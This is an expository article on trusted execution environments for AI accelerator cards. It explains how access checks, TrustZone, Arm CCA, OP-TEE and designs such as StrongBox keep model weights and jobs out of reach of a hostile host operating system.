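# Trusted execution environments on AI accelerator cards: keeping model-access checks out of the operating system's reach

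## The accelerator job, the untrusted operating system and the access check

A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation to protect its code and data even when the operating system is hostile. Processor manufacturers built the early TEEs for ordinary programs. Since about 2018, researchers and later chip makers have extended them to AI accelerators, the processors that do the arithmetic of neural networks. A TEE on an accelerator can keep a model locked until someone authorized to permit its use has done so, whatever the machine's operating system does.

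An accelerator card is a board with its own memory and a processor, which may be a graphics processing unit (GPU) or a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built for neural networks. The card plugs into a host computer, usually over the PCI Express (PCIe) bus, and the host runs its own operating system and drivers. Phones and small boards instead have an NPU on the same chip as the main processor.

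A model's owner often does not own the machine it runs on. In *GUARDAIN*, a security design for a Huawei data-centre NPU, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues describe three parties who do not trust one another: the provider who trained the model at great expense, the customer whose data go into it, and the cloud company that runs the hardware. An accelerator normally runs whatever the host's operating system sends it, so the cloud company, or anyone who breaks into its operating system, controls both the model and the data.

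A job is one unit of work sent to an accelerator. It consists of the program to run, the addresses of its inputs and outputs, and its settings. An access check determines whether a job may use a given model on a given accelerator, and enforces the result.

### One job from application to result

Dhar and colleagues use matrix multiplication, a basic operation of machine learning, as their running example. So does *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), which presents an early TEE design for GPUs. The application needs only a few lines of code to fill two matrices, M1 and M2, copy them to the card, multiply them there and copy the product, M3, back. On the Huawei card, these lines become three tasks: a copy in, a multiplication and a copy out.

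The host first reserves regions of the card's memory for the example's three matrices, the multiplication program and a workspace for intermediate values. A runtime library turns the application's calls into commands. The driver, the part of the host's operating system that operates the device, sends those commands to the card and manages the card's memory. On a GPU, the driver also writes the page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in card memory.

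The matrices then travel by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads or writes memory by itself while the main processor does other work. The input/output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which parts of main memory a device can reach through DMA. It protects well against a faulty or malicious device but poorly against a hostile operating system, because the operating system configures it, as El-Hadedy points out in *WADJET* (2026), a design for small accelerators on programmable chips.

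To start the multiplication, the host writes to the device registers, the addresses through which software gives an accelerator its commands. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) explains that these registers look to software like ordinary memory addresses. The processor recognises the address range and passes the access to the PCIe root complex, the hardware at the top of the bus, which forwards it to the right card.

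The contents of the registers vary by device. On the NVIDIA GPUs that Volos and colleagues studied, the runtime places a group of commands in a buffer, then writes a pointer to the group into a single register. The card's command processor fetches the group, which contains the multiplication program's base address, entry point and parameters. The Huawei card keeps a task buffer in its own memory. Each task contains the addresses of its program, data and workspace, and an execute command starts the card's scheduler working through the list.

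El-Hadedy's accelerator is simpler still. A job is one matrix multiplication and takes twelve register writes, totaling 96 bytes: two for each of the three addresses (inputs, weights, output), one for each of the three matrix sizes, two for control settings, and a final one for the start bit. One pass of the small language model in his tests requires 210 such jobs.

When the multiplication ends, M3 is in card memory, and a second DMA transfer copies it to the host. On a phone chip, the accelerator usually shares main memory with the processor, so the data doesn't need to be copied, but the accelerator also has no separate memory.

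The hardware never checks during this sequence whether anyone permitted the job. The small accelerator accepts each register write separately and runs whatever its registers contain when the start bit arrives.

So far, the untrusted operating system has been the host's, but a card can also run its own. The control processor on the Huawei card, for example, boots a minimal Linux kernel. Dhar and colleagues distrust everything on the host, including its operating system, but trust the card's operating system once the card has verified it at start-up. El-Hadedy's accelerator is on the same chip as the processor, and he distrusts the operating system that runs on that processor.

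### What has to be trusted

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) divides the protection of a TEE into three properties. Confidentiality means that the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never has. Integrity means that the hardware detects tampering with that memory, including putting old contents back. Attestation means that the hardware signs a statement of what it is and which software it has loaded, so that a remote party can check this before trusting it. Other designs provide the same protection in different ways, and some isolate memory without encrypting it.

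The trusted computing base (TCB) is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Jang and colleagues describe the smaller TCB that a TEE provides as the processor and the critical code inside the TEE; it no longer includes the rest of the operating system.

How much code is critical depends heavily on the driver. In *SoK*, a survey of 51 accelerator TEEs from the 2026 NDSS security conference, Wang, Huang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines in NVIDIA's kernel driver and 5.0 million in AMD's. If a design puts a whole driver of that size inside the TEE, users must trust all of it. Alternatively, the driver can stay outside and receive only encrypted material, since it can allocate memory and queue work without reading what it handles. Dhar and colleagues took this approach. Their TCB is the NPU alone, and they added about 2,000 lines of code. Users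 must also trust the firmware that was already on the card.

Trust in a card has to begin with a part that nothing else verifies. *Hardware root of trust*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, defines this part as an "inherently trusted combination of hardware and firmware that maintains the integrity of information". On an accelerator, it is typically a small hardware block with a key set by the manufacturer. Huawei's design stores the key in fuses on the chip, where no software can extract it, and the card derives its later keys from that one. A program that imitates the card lacks the key, so it cannot pass as the card.

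### Four questions an access check can answer

Hardware can control which software reaches an accelerator by reserving the device registers for one trusted program and rejecting every other access. HIX, designed by Jang and colleagues, does this for GPUs by moving the critical parts of the driver out of the host's operating system and letting only those parts access the registers. Such filters are fast and add little overhead, but they check each access separately. El-Hadedy raises a more serious objection, which is that the software that changes an address or resends a job is the accelerator's regular operator, so it is authorized to use the bus and the filter does not stop it.

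One access check decides whether a model may be decrypted on a particular card. The owner encrypts the weights and shares the key only with a card whose identity and firmware have been verified. The card needs to make this check only when the model loads. Dhar and colleagues decrypt the model once and leave it in card memory across many rounds of queries. The decrypted weights are then available to every job that the card accepts, so a card that makes only this check cannot control what happens to the model afterwards.

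This check establishes whether the exact job was approved, so it covers the program, the addresses, the sizes and the order of the steps together. Approving the parts separately is too weak. In El-Hadedy's software model, a check on each register write let through jobs that mixed writes from two approved jobs, while a check on the whole job let none of them through. Dhar and colleagues apply the idea to a complete model. Their card verifies the sequence of programs, and the start address of each, before it decrypts the weights.

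The access check must also establish whether the permitted use is exhausted, because an approved job sent a second time unchanged passes all the tests above. To refuse it, the trusted side needs a record of what it has already allowed. El-Hadedy numbers the approvals, accepts only a number higher than the last, and marks it as used before the job starts. An attacker may then target this record. Resetting El-Hadedy's hardware clears both the record and the key, so he has to require that untrusted software cannot trigger a reset and load a different key. A limit on use can also sit inside the model's own programs. Dhar and colleagues mention that a provider could have these programs refuse to answer after a set number of queries. The card's check of the program sequence would then prevent the host from removing the limit.

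People misunderstand what a TEE on an accelerator guarantees mostly because they treat an answer to one of these four questions as an answer to all of them. A cloud customer with a secret medical record cares mainly about who can reach the device and read its memory. A company that sells a thousand uses of a model needs an answer to the fourth question, and a design that perfectly protects the medical record may have no counter for those uses.

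### Why a verdict alone enforces nothing

Suppose trusted code examines a job and returns the correct answer, yes or no, to the driver, which is part of the host's operating system. A hostile operating system can ignore the answer and start the job anyway, or replace the few instructions that compare the answer with "yes". Moving the check into more secure hardware does not fix this as long as the operating system can start the job without help.

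The trusted side must therefore hold something the job cannot run without. In the published designs, this is a key, the device registers or a memory mapping. Each leaves a gap on its own, and designers usually combine them.

A key keeps the weights unreadable until the access check has passed. Once the card decrypts them, they sit in card memory in plain form, where a host that still has a DMA mapping to that memory can read them. Dhar and colleagues prevent this by letting the card use the key only after it has removed the host's mappings. When the host tells the card to run the model, the card first removes the host's mappings for the model, the data and the workspace. The card's scheduler starts the decryption program only after the card's memory manager confirms the removal. If the removal fails, the run stops. After the computation, the card encrypts the result with the data owner's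 key before letting the host see that region of memory again. Interrupting the card partway doesn't help the host, because the next step still waits for its confirmation.

An operating system can be kept from writing to an accelerator's registers without any change to the accelerator. In HIX, the host's operating system keeps some harmless duties, such as assigning virtual addresses, but it cannot write to the GPU's registers. Jang and colleagues also had to freeze the routing in the PCIe root complex, because an operating system that can redirect traffic bound for the card does not need to write to the registers directly. They built their prototype on an emulated machine with a real GPU because no processor on the market had the hardware changes the design requires.

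El-Hadedy puts a gate in front of the registers as the only path from the processor to the accelerator. The gate holds each job until it has verified the whole job, then performs the twelve register writes itself. Software still submits every job but can no longer start one. The gate does not hide the weights, and El-Hadedy leaves protecting stored data to other systems. This is a serious limit if the aim is to control a model rather than a device, because an operating system that can read an unencrypted model file can copy it to another machine without a gate.

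A memory mapping on its own keeps the host from directly accessing a region of card memory, but the host can still send the card a command that makes it copy the weights out.

### The same job under a hostile operating system

Let M1 hold a customer's data and M2 one layer of a valuable model, and run the multiplication again on an unprotected card.

Before the weights reach the card, they pass through the host's main memory, where the operating system can read or replace them. Once they are on the card, the driver can read card memory through the address range that the card exposes to the host, or map that range into the address space of a program of its own. Volos and colleagues note that virtual machines do not help, because the hypervisor, the software that runs them, assigns virtual devices to them. Wang and colleagues consider direct reading harder on cards with separate memory than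 on chips where the processor and accelerator share memory.

Changing an address is more subtle. The host decides where the output, M3, goes. If it places M3 over the region that holds the model, releasing the result also releases weights, which the recipient can read even if the result is encrypted in transit. Dhar and colleagues respond with a rule in the card's memory manager that rejects any request for memory already in use. Changing a size has a similar effect, since the accelerator then reads or writes beyond the intended matrix.

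Each task on the Huawei card also identifies its program by a start address, which the driver fills in. A hostile driver can substitute the address of other code, or leave the multiplication alone and add a fourth task that copies part of M2 into the output. Every command in such a list is legal, so a card that checks only whether commands are well formed will run it.

A neural network is a long chain of such tasks, and the operating system can drop one, run two in the wrong order, stop early or repeat an old one. Wang and colleagues argue that authenticating single commands is not enough for AI models, because the steps depend on one another, and they name Graviton as an example of this weakness. El-Hadedy instead describes Graviton as authenticating groups of commands and using a counter to catch dropped, repeated or reordered ones. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, but he and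 Wang's group agree that the check has to cover the order of the commands as well as their content.

Other attacks go through the trusted code. This code often has to get facts from the operating system, such as the address of a job's page table, and the operating system can supply a false value. Researchers call this an Iago attack. If the trusted code uses a false address, it protects the wrong region of memory and leaves the real one open. Replaying an old register value can cause the same kind of error. Debugging tools offer another route because they can inspect card memory and time programs, so Dhar and colleagues block those commands.

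The operating system can also substitute another device for the card, such as a software imitation that accepts the job and records everything. A model owner who gives the key to this imitation loses control of the model. Attestation is the defence, but Wang and colleagues found no implementation of it in 34 of the 44 accelerator devices that the surveyed studies used.

Some of these attacks harm the owner more than others. Repeating a job takes one more use than the customer paid for, but stolen weights can't be recovered, and the original card can't stop a copy from running elsewhere by later refusing access. A designer who can't stop every attack should give priority to stopping those that leak the weights.

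### Attackers that most designs leave out

The list above assumes an adversary with full control of the host's software. Most designers defend against that adversary or a slightly stronger one, and the attacks they exclude matter as much as the guarantees they make.

Denial of service is the most common omission. The host's operating system can always switch the card off or decline to pass on a job, and Wang and colleagues report that most designs leave this out of scope. AvaGPU, which schedules work on the processor and the GPU jointly, is one of the few to address delays. The omission is mostly harmless for an access check, since a job that never arrives uses no model, but it matters when permission is supposed to end. An operating system that can withhold any message can also withhold the one that cancels a licence, so a permission that expires by itself is safer than one that lasts until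 it is cancelled.

Side channels leak information through timing, memory access patterns and similar traces. The threat models of HIX, Graviton, the Huawei design and WADJET all exclude them. The Huawei design also exposes some information directly. The host's software needs the model's layout to build its task list, so the network's structure is readable, although the weights are not. The provider can only disguise the layer names.

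The designs differ in which physical attacks they cover. Jang and colleagues exclude attacks on the PCIe bus and the GPU's memory because their design uses an unmodified GPU. Volos and colleagues assume an adversary can listen on the bus, but they trust the memory inside the GPU package, where silicon connections make snooping extremely difficult. Dhar and colleagues argue that a cloud provider gains nothing from physical access, because everything that enters or leaves the card is encrypted and authenticated. El-Hadedy excludes all physical attacks and deliberate fault injection.

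Wang and colleagues count 30 of the 51 designs as open to some kind of physical attack because they lack memory encryption. One likely reason for leaving it out is the delay it adds. Processors encrypt memory in 64-byte blocks, while accelerators move it in kilobytes or megabytes, and the two sides have to reconcile their records. In the survey's simulation of an NPU running language models of roughly 1 to 9 billion parameters, this reconciliation added 48 to 73 per cent to the time before the first word of output and 40 to 45 per cent to the time for the rest. The simulation assumed a fixed delay for every cryptographic operation, so these figures show the scale of the problem but are not measurements of a product.

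Excluding physical attacks from the threat model is easier to defend when the card sits in a data centre, where the operator can lock the room, than when a company licenses a model to a customer who keeps the card on his own premises. That customer has physical access to the card, and he is the person the access check is meant to restrain.

### Fifty-one designs, and where they put the control

Wang and colleagues searched Google Scholar for combinations of accelerator and TEE terms. The search returned more than 20,000 results, and they stopped at the 200th because most later results were irrelevant. They kept studies that used at least one TEE mechanism to protect computation on at least one accelerator. Academic papers also had to describe a detailed defence of the accelerator's workflow, rather than of devices in general. The team then followed citations in both directions and ended up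 with 51 studies, 41 of them from 2022 or later.

A search of this kind finds published research, so it can easily miss a commercial product whose maker publishes little. It covers only four designs from industry. The studies are also not all independent. PipeLLM counts as a separate design, although the survey lists exactly the same protective hardware for it as for NVIDIA's H100 card. The totals therefore describe what researchers have written about and are weak evidence of what is in use.

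The survey groups the designs by where the component that controls the TEE is located. The numbers below are counts of the rows in its overview of the designs.

| Type | Where the control sits | Designs | Recommended for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Privileged software on the main processor | 16 | Cloud companies that buy commercial accelerators |
| Accelerator | The accelerator, its board, or added hardware on the bus | 31 | Accelerator manufacturers |
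| Mixed | Both sides | 4 | Companies able to design both, such as Apple or Huawei |

Control on the host needs no new accelerator and can be fixed by a software update, but it adds code to the most privileged software on the machine. Control on the accelerator relies on hardware that the host cannot reach, but it usually requires a modified card or an extra component. Designs of this second type are the most common in the table, but several ran only in simulators of commercial chips, so their number overstates how far the approach has come. Three of the four mixed designs are the industry schemes from Arm, AMD and Intel, which build on a common PCIe standard for connecting a device to a protected virtual machine.

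Designs of the accelerator type can still depend on the main processor. Of all 51 designs, 42 rely on a TEE in that processor, often to protect the application and its keys while the accelerator protects the computation. A flaw in the processor's TEE can therefore undo the card's protection. The other nine, including the Huawei design, do without a processor TEE, and Wang and colleagues conclude that one is useful but not necessary.

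Only 12 of the 51 teams released their source code, so outsiders must take most of the security claims on trust. Portability is also poor, since 43 of the designs support only one type of accelerator and 40 support only one processor architecture. Of the sixteen designs with control on the host, ten use Arm processors. Seven of those use TrustZone, the Arm feature that divides a processor into a normal world for the ordinary operating system and a secure world for trusted code.

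## How a processor is split into a normal world and a secure world

With TrustZone, each core switches between the normal world and the secure world, so the chip doesn't need a second processor. The host's operating system, which designers distrust, runs in the normal world. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2020), a guide to TrustZone, explains that a system like Linux is too large to secure completely, while a small trusted system has fewer places to attack. TrustZone is best known from phones, but servers have it too. Kunpeng's *What's New* lists a June 2026 update to the documentation of a TrustZone kit for Huawei's server processors.

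### One extra bit on every memory access

A bit in a control register determines which world a core is in. When the core reads or writes memory, the request on the chip's internal bus carries a matching signal, 0 for secure and 1 for non-secure, which is Arm's term for the normal world. Arm suggests thinking of this signal as an extra address bit, so that secure address 0x8000 and normal address 0x8000 are two different locations. The caches also keep them separate, so the normal world cannot read secure data left in them.

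Software in the normal world can make only non-secure memory requests, whatever its page tables contain. Software in the secure world can choose secure or non-secure requests for each page, so it can read normal-world memory as well as its own. Trusted code needs this access to read service requests that normal-world programs leave for it.

Each world has its own privilege levels, which Arm calls exception levels (EL). In the normal world, applications run at EL0, the operating system's kernel at EL1 and a hypervisor at EL2. The secure world runs trusted applications at EL0 and a trusted operating system at EL1. Armv8.4 later added a secure EL2 because some devices needed to keep several trusted operating systems apart. Privilege level and world are independent, so a normal-world kernel has no more access to secure memory than a normal-world application does.

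The secure monitor runs at EL3, above all of these. It is the most privileged software on the processor and the only software that can move a core between worlds.

### Crossing from one world to the other

A normal-world kernel requests entry to the secure world by executing the secure monitor call (SMC) instruction, which applications cannot use. The instruction takes the core to a fixed entry point in the monitor, so the kernel can specify a request but cannot choose where secure code starts running. The monitor handles some requests itself, such as power management requests, and forwards others to the trusted operating system. To forward a request, it saves the normal world's registers, loads the secure world's, changes the bit that selects the world, and switches execution to the trusted operating system. It does the same in reverse to return to the normal world.

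The monitor must save the registers in software because the processor has only one copy of its general-purpose registers and of most others. If the monitor left part of a model's key in a register, the normal world could read it after the return. Memory filters would not detect this, because reading a register does not access memory. Chip makers can start from an existing monitor instead of writing their own. *Trusted Firmware-A Documentation* describes the open-source reference version and encourages users to do their own security testing.

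The ordinary operating system usually decides when the secure world runs. Arm concedes that this looks odd, but argues that a trusted service leaks nothing when it is blocked. As with other denial of service, the delay matters mainly when a permission is supposed to end. Arm's interrupt controller can give secure interrupts priority over normal ones, so a secure timer could force a switch to the secure world.

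### The filters that enforce the split

The signal on the bus takes effect only when hardware acts on it, and TrustZone puts that hardware in front of the memory and the devices.

For devices, the filter is usually part of the interconnect, the wiring that joins the parts of the chip. The chip's designer makes each device secure, non-secure or configurable at start-up, and a configurable device begins as secure. If the normal world tries to reach a secure device, the interconnect blocks the access and returns a fault. This can keep the ordinary operating system from reaching the registers of an accelerator on the same chip.

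Main memory is too large to belong to a single world, so a separate filter, the TrustZone Address Space Controller (TZASC), divides it into regions. Arm's *CoreLink TrustZone Address Space Controller TZC-380 Technical Reference Manual* (2008) documents an early version. Each region has a start address, a size and four permissions: secure read, secure write, normal read and normal write. Where regions overlap, the permissions of the highest-numbered region apply. The filter returns zeros for a forbidden read and discards a forbidden write.

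By default, the TZC-380 forwards an address before it has finished checking the permission, and holds back only the data. This saves time and is harmless with ordinary memory, but the manual also warns that it is a risk if the component behind the filter reacts to the address alone.

Some devices that access memory by themselves mark their requests with the correct world. Others were not designed for TrustZone, so the chip has to add the mark for them. The designer can fix the mark in the wiring or let secure software set it at start-up, but either way the device can reach only one world's memory. The System Memory Management Unit (SMMU), Arm's version of the IOMMU, is more flexible because it can set the world for each page, as the processor does.

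### How an unfiltered device could read secure memory

Suppose the trusted operating system keeps a model's key in secure memory. The normal-world kernel cannot read the key directly, but it controls a DMA engine, a device that copies blocks of memory. The kernel writes the key's address into the engine's registers as the source and the address of a normal-world buffer as the destination, then starts the copy. If the engine reaches memory by a path without a filter, or marks all its requests as secure, it copies the key into the buffer, and the kernel can read it there without the processor ever making a forbidden access.

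Both faults are easy to make. Arm notes that older device designs often send no security signal or always send the same one. Designers can also easily underestimate the number of paths. In a chip that Microchip documents, the processor uses one port of the memory controller, while USB, display, graphics, network, storage and DMA devices share four others. Microchip puts a filter on each of the five ports. If only the processor's port had a filter, all those devices could still read secure memory.

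An accelerator is this kind of device, so a driver in the normal world can use it the same way the kernel used the DMA engine.

A filter that only separates the two worlds also does not stop normal-world devices from accessing one another's buffers. STMicroelectronics uses a version that can distinguish those devices by an identifier in up to nine memory regions.

### Why the secure side starts first

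The first code to run after power-on can write the filters' settings, so the secure side has to start before the ordinary operating system. Otherwise, the ordinary system could keep exclusive control of the filters' registers or plant code in memory that the trusted system would later use.

Azeria Labs, a site on Arm security research, lists the stages in Arm's reference firmware:

1. The processor runs code from a read-only memory on the chip.
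2. That code loads the trusted boot firmware.
3. The secure monitor starts.
4. The trusted operating system starts, if the device has one.
5. The normal world's firmware starts, and the ordinary operating system follows.

Each boot stage verifies the next before running it. Nothing verifies the first stage, so it is stored in memory that nobody can rewrite or replace.

Secure software can lock the settings once they are correct. On the TZC-380, it selects the regions to lock, and a pulse on a dedicated signal makes their settings read-only until the next reset. Arm presents this as protection against erroneous writes. It also limits an attacker who later finds a bug in the trusted software, because even secure code can no longer open a locked region.

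Software can't move a locked region between the two worlds. In the manual's example memory map, the regions of the trusted kernel and its applications are locked, but a 512 KB region that regularly switches between the worlds is not. Requests that the filter has already accepted complete under the old settings, so before switching a region on a running system, software should get other devices to stop using it. Software must also deal with any data left in the caches.

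Even with a correct start-up order, an attacker could exploit a known bug by installing an old version of the trusted software. To detect old versions, many chips include a counter that can only go up. An update raises the counter, and at the next start the chip compares the firmware's version with it. Manufacturers also blow fuses in the finished product so that nobody can attach a debugger to the secure world.

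The manufacturer decides what happens when verification fails. In an example from Arm, a phone whose trusted operating system fails the check still starts without it. A permission service in the secure world would then be missing, and the model would stay locked only if its key could not be obtained anywhere else.

### OP-TEE on NVIDIA's Jetson boards

OP-TEE is an open-source trusted operating system. ST-Ericsson wrote the original, and the engineering organisation Linaro now hosts the project. NVIDIA documents its use on Jetson, a line of small AI boards with an Arm processor and a GPU on one chip. During start-up, the bootloader reserves a part of memory called TZ-DRAM, where OP-TEE runs.

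The two worlds work as client and server. An ordinary program, the client, calls a library, which passes the request to the OP-TEE driver in the Linux kernel. The driver then calls the monitor. On the Jetson Orin boards, the monitor passes the request directly to OP-TEE, which selects the trusted application to handle it. On the newer Jetson AGX Thor, which has a secure EL2, a small layer called Hafnium sits between the monitor and OP-TEE. The result returns to the client along the same path. A trusted application never initiates contact with the normal world.

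OP-TEE still depends on Linux for some services. Arm describes a helper program, the tee-supplicant, that runs in the normal world and handles tasks such as storage. If a trusted application stores the count of a model's remaining uses this way, the file passes through Linux, which the count is meant to restrict. Encryption can stop Linux from editing the count, but not from returning an older copy of the file with the old count. The application would need a hardware counter to detect that.

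### Asking whether a model may run

Suppose a translation program on a Jetson board requests model 12. The program's owner has a licence for that model but not for model 40, and a trusted application holds the keys to both. The service is hypothetical, but the call follows the same path as a call in OP-TEE.

The program puts its request in a shared buffer. The request contains the model's number, the licence, the licence's length and an address for the answer. The buffer has to be in normal memory because the program can't access any other kind. The driver then gives the monitor the buffer's physical address, since the two worlds don't share virtual addresses. The monitor switches the core to the secure world, and OP-TEE starts the trusted application.

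The trusted application copies the whole request into secure memory. It uses only this copy to verify the licence's signature, compare the licence with the model number and decide whether to grant the request. It then writes the answer to the shared buffer, and the core returns to the normal world. Only the request and the answer pass through the shared memory, so the models' keys and the record of past uses stay in the secure world.

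Anything in the buffer may be false, because the program may be malicious or other software may have replaced its message before the trusted application read it. Arm therefore requires the secure side to authenticate requests itself, but leaves the method to each service. Azeria Labs warns that failing to validate this input can let an attacker gain secure privileges.

The trusted application has to copy the buffer's contents before checking them because only one core has switched worlds. The others may still be running normal-world software, which can write to the buffer. Without the copy, the application might read model number 12 from the buffer, find a valid licence, and then read the number again to look up the key. If a program on another core changes the 12 to 40 between the two reads, the application releases the key for model 40, which is unlicensed, even though its check was correct.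 Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. Copying first prevents it because later changes to the buffer don't affect the copy.

The same error can occur during the copying. If the application checks the licence's length in the buffer and then reads the length again to make the copy, an attacker can increase it between the two reads, so that the copy overwrites secure memory beyond the space meant for the licence. The application should read each value only once.

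Trusted code must separately check the address where the caller wants the answer written. It can write to both worlds' memory, so without this check a caller could supply an address in secure memory and trick the application into overwriting its own records.

Copying works for a licence of a few kilobytes but not for the model's weights, which can take up gigabytes, because the secure on-chip memory in a typical system holds only a couple of hundred kilobytes. For weights, the secure side can instead change the memory filter to block the normal world, including the devices it controls, from the region that holds them. It then verifies the weights in place. The block has to come first because the normal world could otherwise change the weights after the check.

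The filter can also protect the access check's answer. The TZC-380's example map has a 512 KB region that the secure world writes and the normal world can only read, and another with those permissions reversed. The normal world can't tamper with an answer stored in the first region, but the trusted application must still control the key or the accelerator to enforce that answer.

### Realms and the root world

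TrustZone's secure world suits the company that builds the device. According to Azeria Labs, devices originally ran only the trusted applications that came with them. Even now, a trusted application has to trust the secure world's operating system. A model owner renting part of a server may want protection from the host without having to trust the manufacturer's secure software.

Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) addresses this by adding two worlds, the realm world and the root world. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021), a second guide in the same series, describes the hardware part of CCA, the Realm Management Extension. The realm world holds protected virtual machines called realms. The host's hypervisor still gives a realm its memory and processor time but cannot read its contents or interfere with its execution. The root world contains only the monitor, which used to count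 as part of the secure world.

Root software can access all memory. The secure and realm worlds can each access their own memory and the normal world's, but not each other's, and the normal world can access only its own. Secure software can therefore access the memory of a virtual machine in the normal world, but not that of a realm. Everyone still has to trust the monitor. It still starts early and, according to *Realm Management Extension (RME)*, a page of the reference firmware's documentation, sets up the managers of the secure and realm worlds before handing over to normal-world software.

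The monitor can reassign memory from one world to another while the machine runs. A table in root memory records which world owns each granule, a block of 4, 16 or 64 KB, and the processor checks this table as well as the usual page tables. When a realm starts, the monitor reassigns granules from the normal world to the realm world, then removes old copies from the caches and discards stored address translations. One gigabyte contains 262,144 granules of 4 KB. A table entry can record the owners of 16 granules, or cover a whole gigabyte if all of it belongs to one world.

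The SMMU makes the same check for GPUs and DMA engines, so a device cannot bypass the table. But in the basic extension, the SMMU classifies devices only as secure or normal. To use an accelerator from inside a realm, a machine needs a further extension, RME-DA, which is one of the industry schemes in the survey by Wang and colleagues.

Granular Data Isolation, an extension from 2024, comes closer to what a model owner needs. It adds two kinds of memory that only certain trusted devices can address. Software on the processor cannot address either kind, whichever world it runs in. Arm gives the example of decrypted video, which the operating system can move through a chain of devices but cannot read. Decrypted weights could be kept in the same kind of memory, where an accelerator could read them but no program on the processor could.

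CCA also protects better against physical attacks. Machines with the new extension encrypt external memory, using a separate key or a variation of a key for each world. For TrustZone alone, Arm only warns that memory outside the chip is easier to read and advises designers to choose carefully what they keep there.

### How finely the filters divide memory

Wang and colleagues compare both of Arm's memory checks with physical memory protection (PMP), the equivalent on the open processor architecture RISC-V. The most privileged firmware controls all three.

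| | TrustZone memory filter | Arm CCA granule check | RISC-V PMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest region | 32 KB | 4 KB | 4 bytes |
| Number of regions | Limited | Unlimited | Limited |
| Separate read and write permissions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Permission to execute code | No | No | Yes |

TrustZone can divide memory more finely than the 32 KB figure suggests. That figure matches the smallest region of the TZC-380, but the filter splits every region into eight parts and can switch each one off, so it can control the smallest region in steps of 4 KB. Driver code for the newer TZC-400, in a repository hosted by Google, requires regions to start and end on 4 KB boundaries. Arm's two checks therefore divide memory about as finely as each other.

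They differ more clearly in the number of regions. The TZC-380 has at most 16 and the TZC-400 nine, while the granule table has a field for every block of memory. *Granule Protection Tables in TF-A* (Powell, 2021) shows that this field can only allow access from one world, all worlds or none. It cannot make a buffer read-only for the normal world, as the old TZC-380 could.

An accelerator's weights can fill one large region, but the other parts of a job are often scattered across memory, and several jobs together soon use up nine regions. Commercial accelerators also need finer permissions than these filters offer. Wang and colleagues conclude that relying too heavily on firmware-controlled filters can severely disrupt an accelerator's work, and that designers therefore add ordinary address translation, which has 4 KB pages, unlimited regions and a full set of permissions. The added protection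 holds only if the untrusted operating system's driver no longer writes the page tables.

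## Controlling the accelerator from the secure world

A driver writes to an accelerator's registers and page tables, and an access check has to prevent the host's operating system from doing so. One way is to move the driver into the secure world, but drivers are large and depend on much of the operating system. In *TZ-LLM*, a system for running language models under TrustZone, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) estimate that the Linux driver for the NPU in Rockchip's RK3588 chip has more than 60,000 lines, including the parts of Linux it relies on. The trusted operating system they started from has 17,000 lines, so adding the driver would more than quadruple its size.

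Compatibility is another obstacle because accelerator makers often supply closed software that runs only on mainstream operating systems, as Moon, Kim and colleagues point out in *ASGARD*, a design for the same family of chips. They also note that a secure world typically has only 10 to 32 MB of memory.

Ordinary applications also need the accelerator, for tasks such as retouching photos. SecDeep, an earlier design, assigns it permanently to the secure world, so they cannot use it. The two worlds could take turns if each had its own driver, but Wang, Shi and colleagues found that each handover of the Rockchip NPU between two full drivers took 32 milliseconds. GPUReplay, another early design, shrinks the secure driver until it can only replay recorded jobs.

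A driver can do most of its work without reading the model or the data, so several designs leave that work to the host's operating system and let trusted code start the job.

### StrongBox: checking a GPU job before it starts

*Building a Lightweight Trusted Execution Environment for Arm GPUs*, by Wang, Deng and colleagues, describes StrongBox, which leaves the GPU driver in the host's Linux and has the secure monitor start each protected job. The designers distrust Linux and the driver and, in this extended version of their work, also the secure world's operating system and applications. The prototype runs on Arm's Juno R2, a development board whose Mali-T624 GPU shares main memory with the processor.

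TrustZone's filter has too few regions to cover a job's scattered buffers, so StrongBox also uses stage-2 translation, a second set of page tables applied after the operating system's own. Hypervisors use this Arm feature to confine virtual machines, but most phones and similar devices leave it off. When the monitor invalidates an entry in the stage-2 tables, Linux loses access to the matching page. These tables restrict only the processor, so the TrustZone filter still has to block other devices.

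A protected job goes through these steps:

1. The user agrees on a key with the monitor and supplies encrypted data. The Linux driver places the data and the GPU program in a reserved region of 256 MB and builds the GPU's page table in a separate region of 8 MB.
2. The driver holds back other jobs, waits until the GPU is idle and calls the monitor.
3. The monitor cuts Linux off from the GPU's registers and from the job's memory. It also blocks other devices from that memory.
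4. The monitor looks for a hidden job still running on the GPU. It then checks that the page table maps no buffer twice and none outside the reserved region.
5. The monitor decrypts the data and compares keyed hashes of the data and program with those the user supplied. If they match, it redirects the GPU's completion signal, called an interrupt, to itself and writes the start command.
6. When the interrupt arrives, the monitor encrypts the results and gives the memory, registers and interrupt back to Linux.

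The monitor blocks Linux's access to the registers and memory before checking them, so that Linux cannot change the job after the check. Once the GPU has started, the processor returns to Linux, which can do other work but still cannot access the GPU.

Many programs consist of several jobs. Each job's signature covers its code and its position in the sequence, so Linux cannot reorder the jobs unnoticed. A result that the next job needs can stay unencrypted between jobs, while the monitor blocks Linux, other devices and the GPU itself from accessing the memory that holds it.

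The commercial GPU made some of these checks awkward. Arm's closed library sometimes put two buffers on the same page, so reopening one would have exposed the other. The team added a page to each buffer to prevent this. The GPU's task pointer also doesn't point directly to the program, and the task doesn't include the program's length. The team found the program by reverse engineering and calculated its length from an unofficial description of the instruction format. A new GPU generation could require the same work again.

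StrongBox adds 1,522 lines of code to the monitor's firmware and 349 to the Linux side. The trusted computing base excludes both the GPU driver (about 30,000 lines) and the secure world's operating system, OP-TEE (about 340,000 lines). On six programs from Rodinia, a set of GPU benchmarks, the slowdown ranged from 4.70 to 15.26 per cent. The longest-running program slowed down least, from 49.4 to 51.8 seconds. None of the six is a neural network, and the 256 MB region is too small for the weights of most language models, so these figures give little indication of how much protecting a language model would slow it down.

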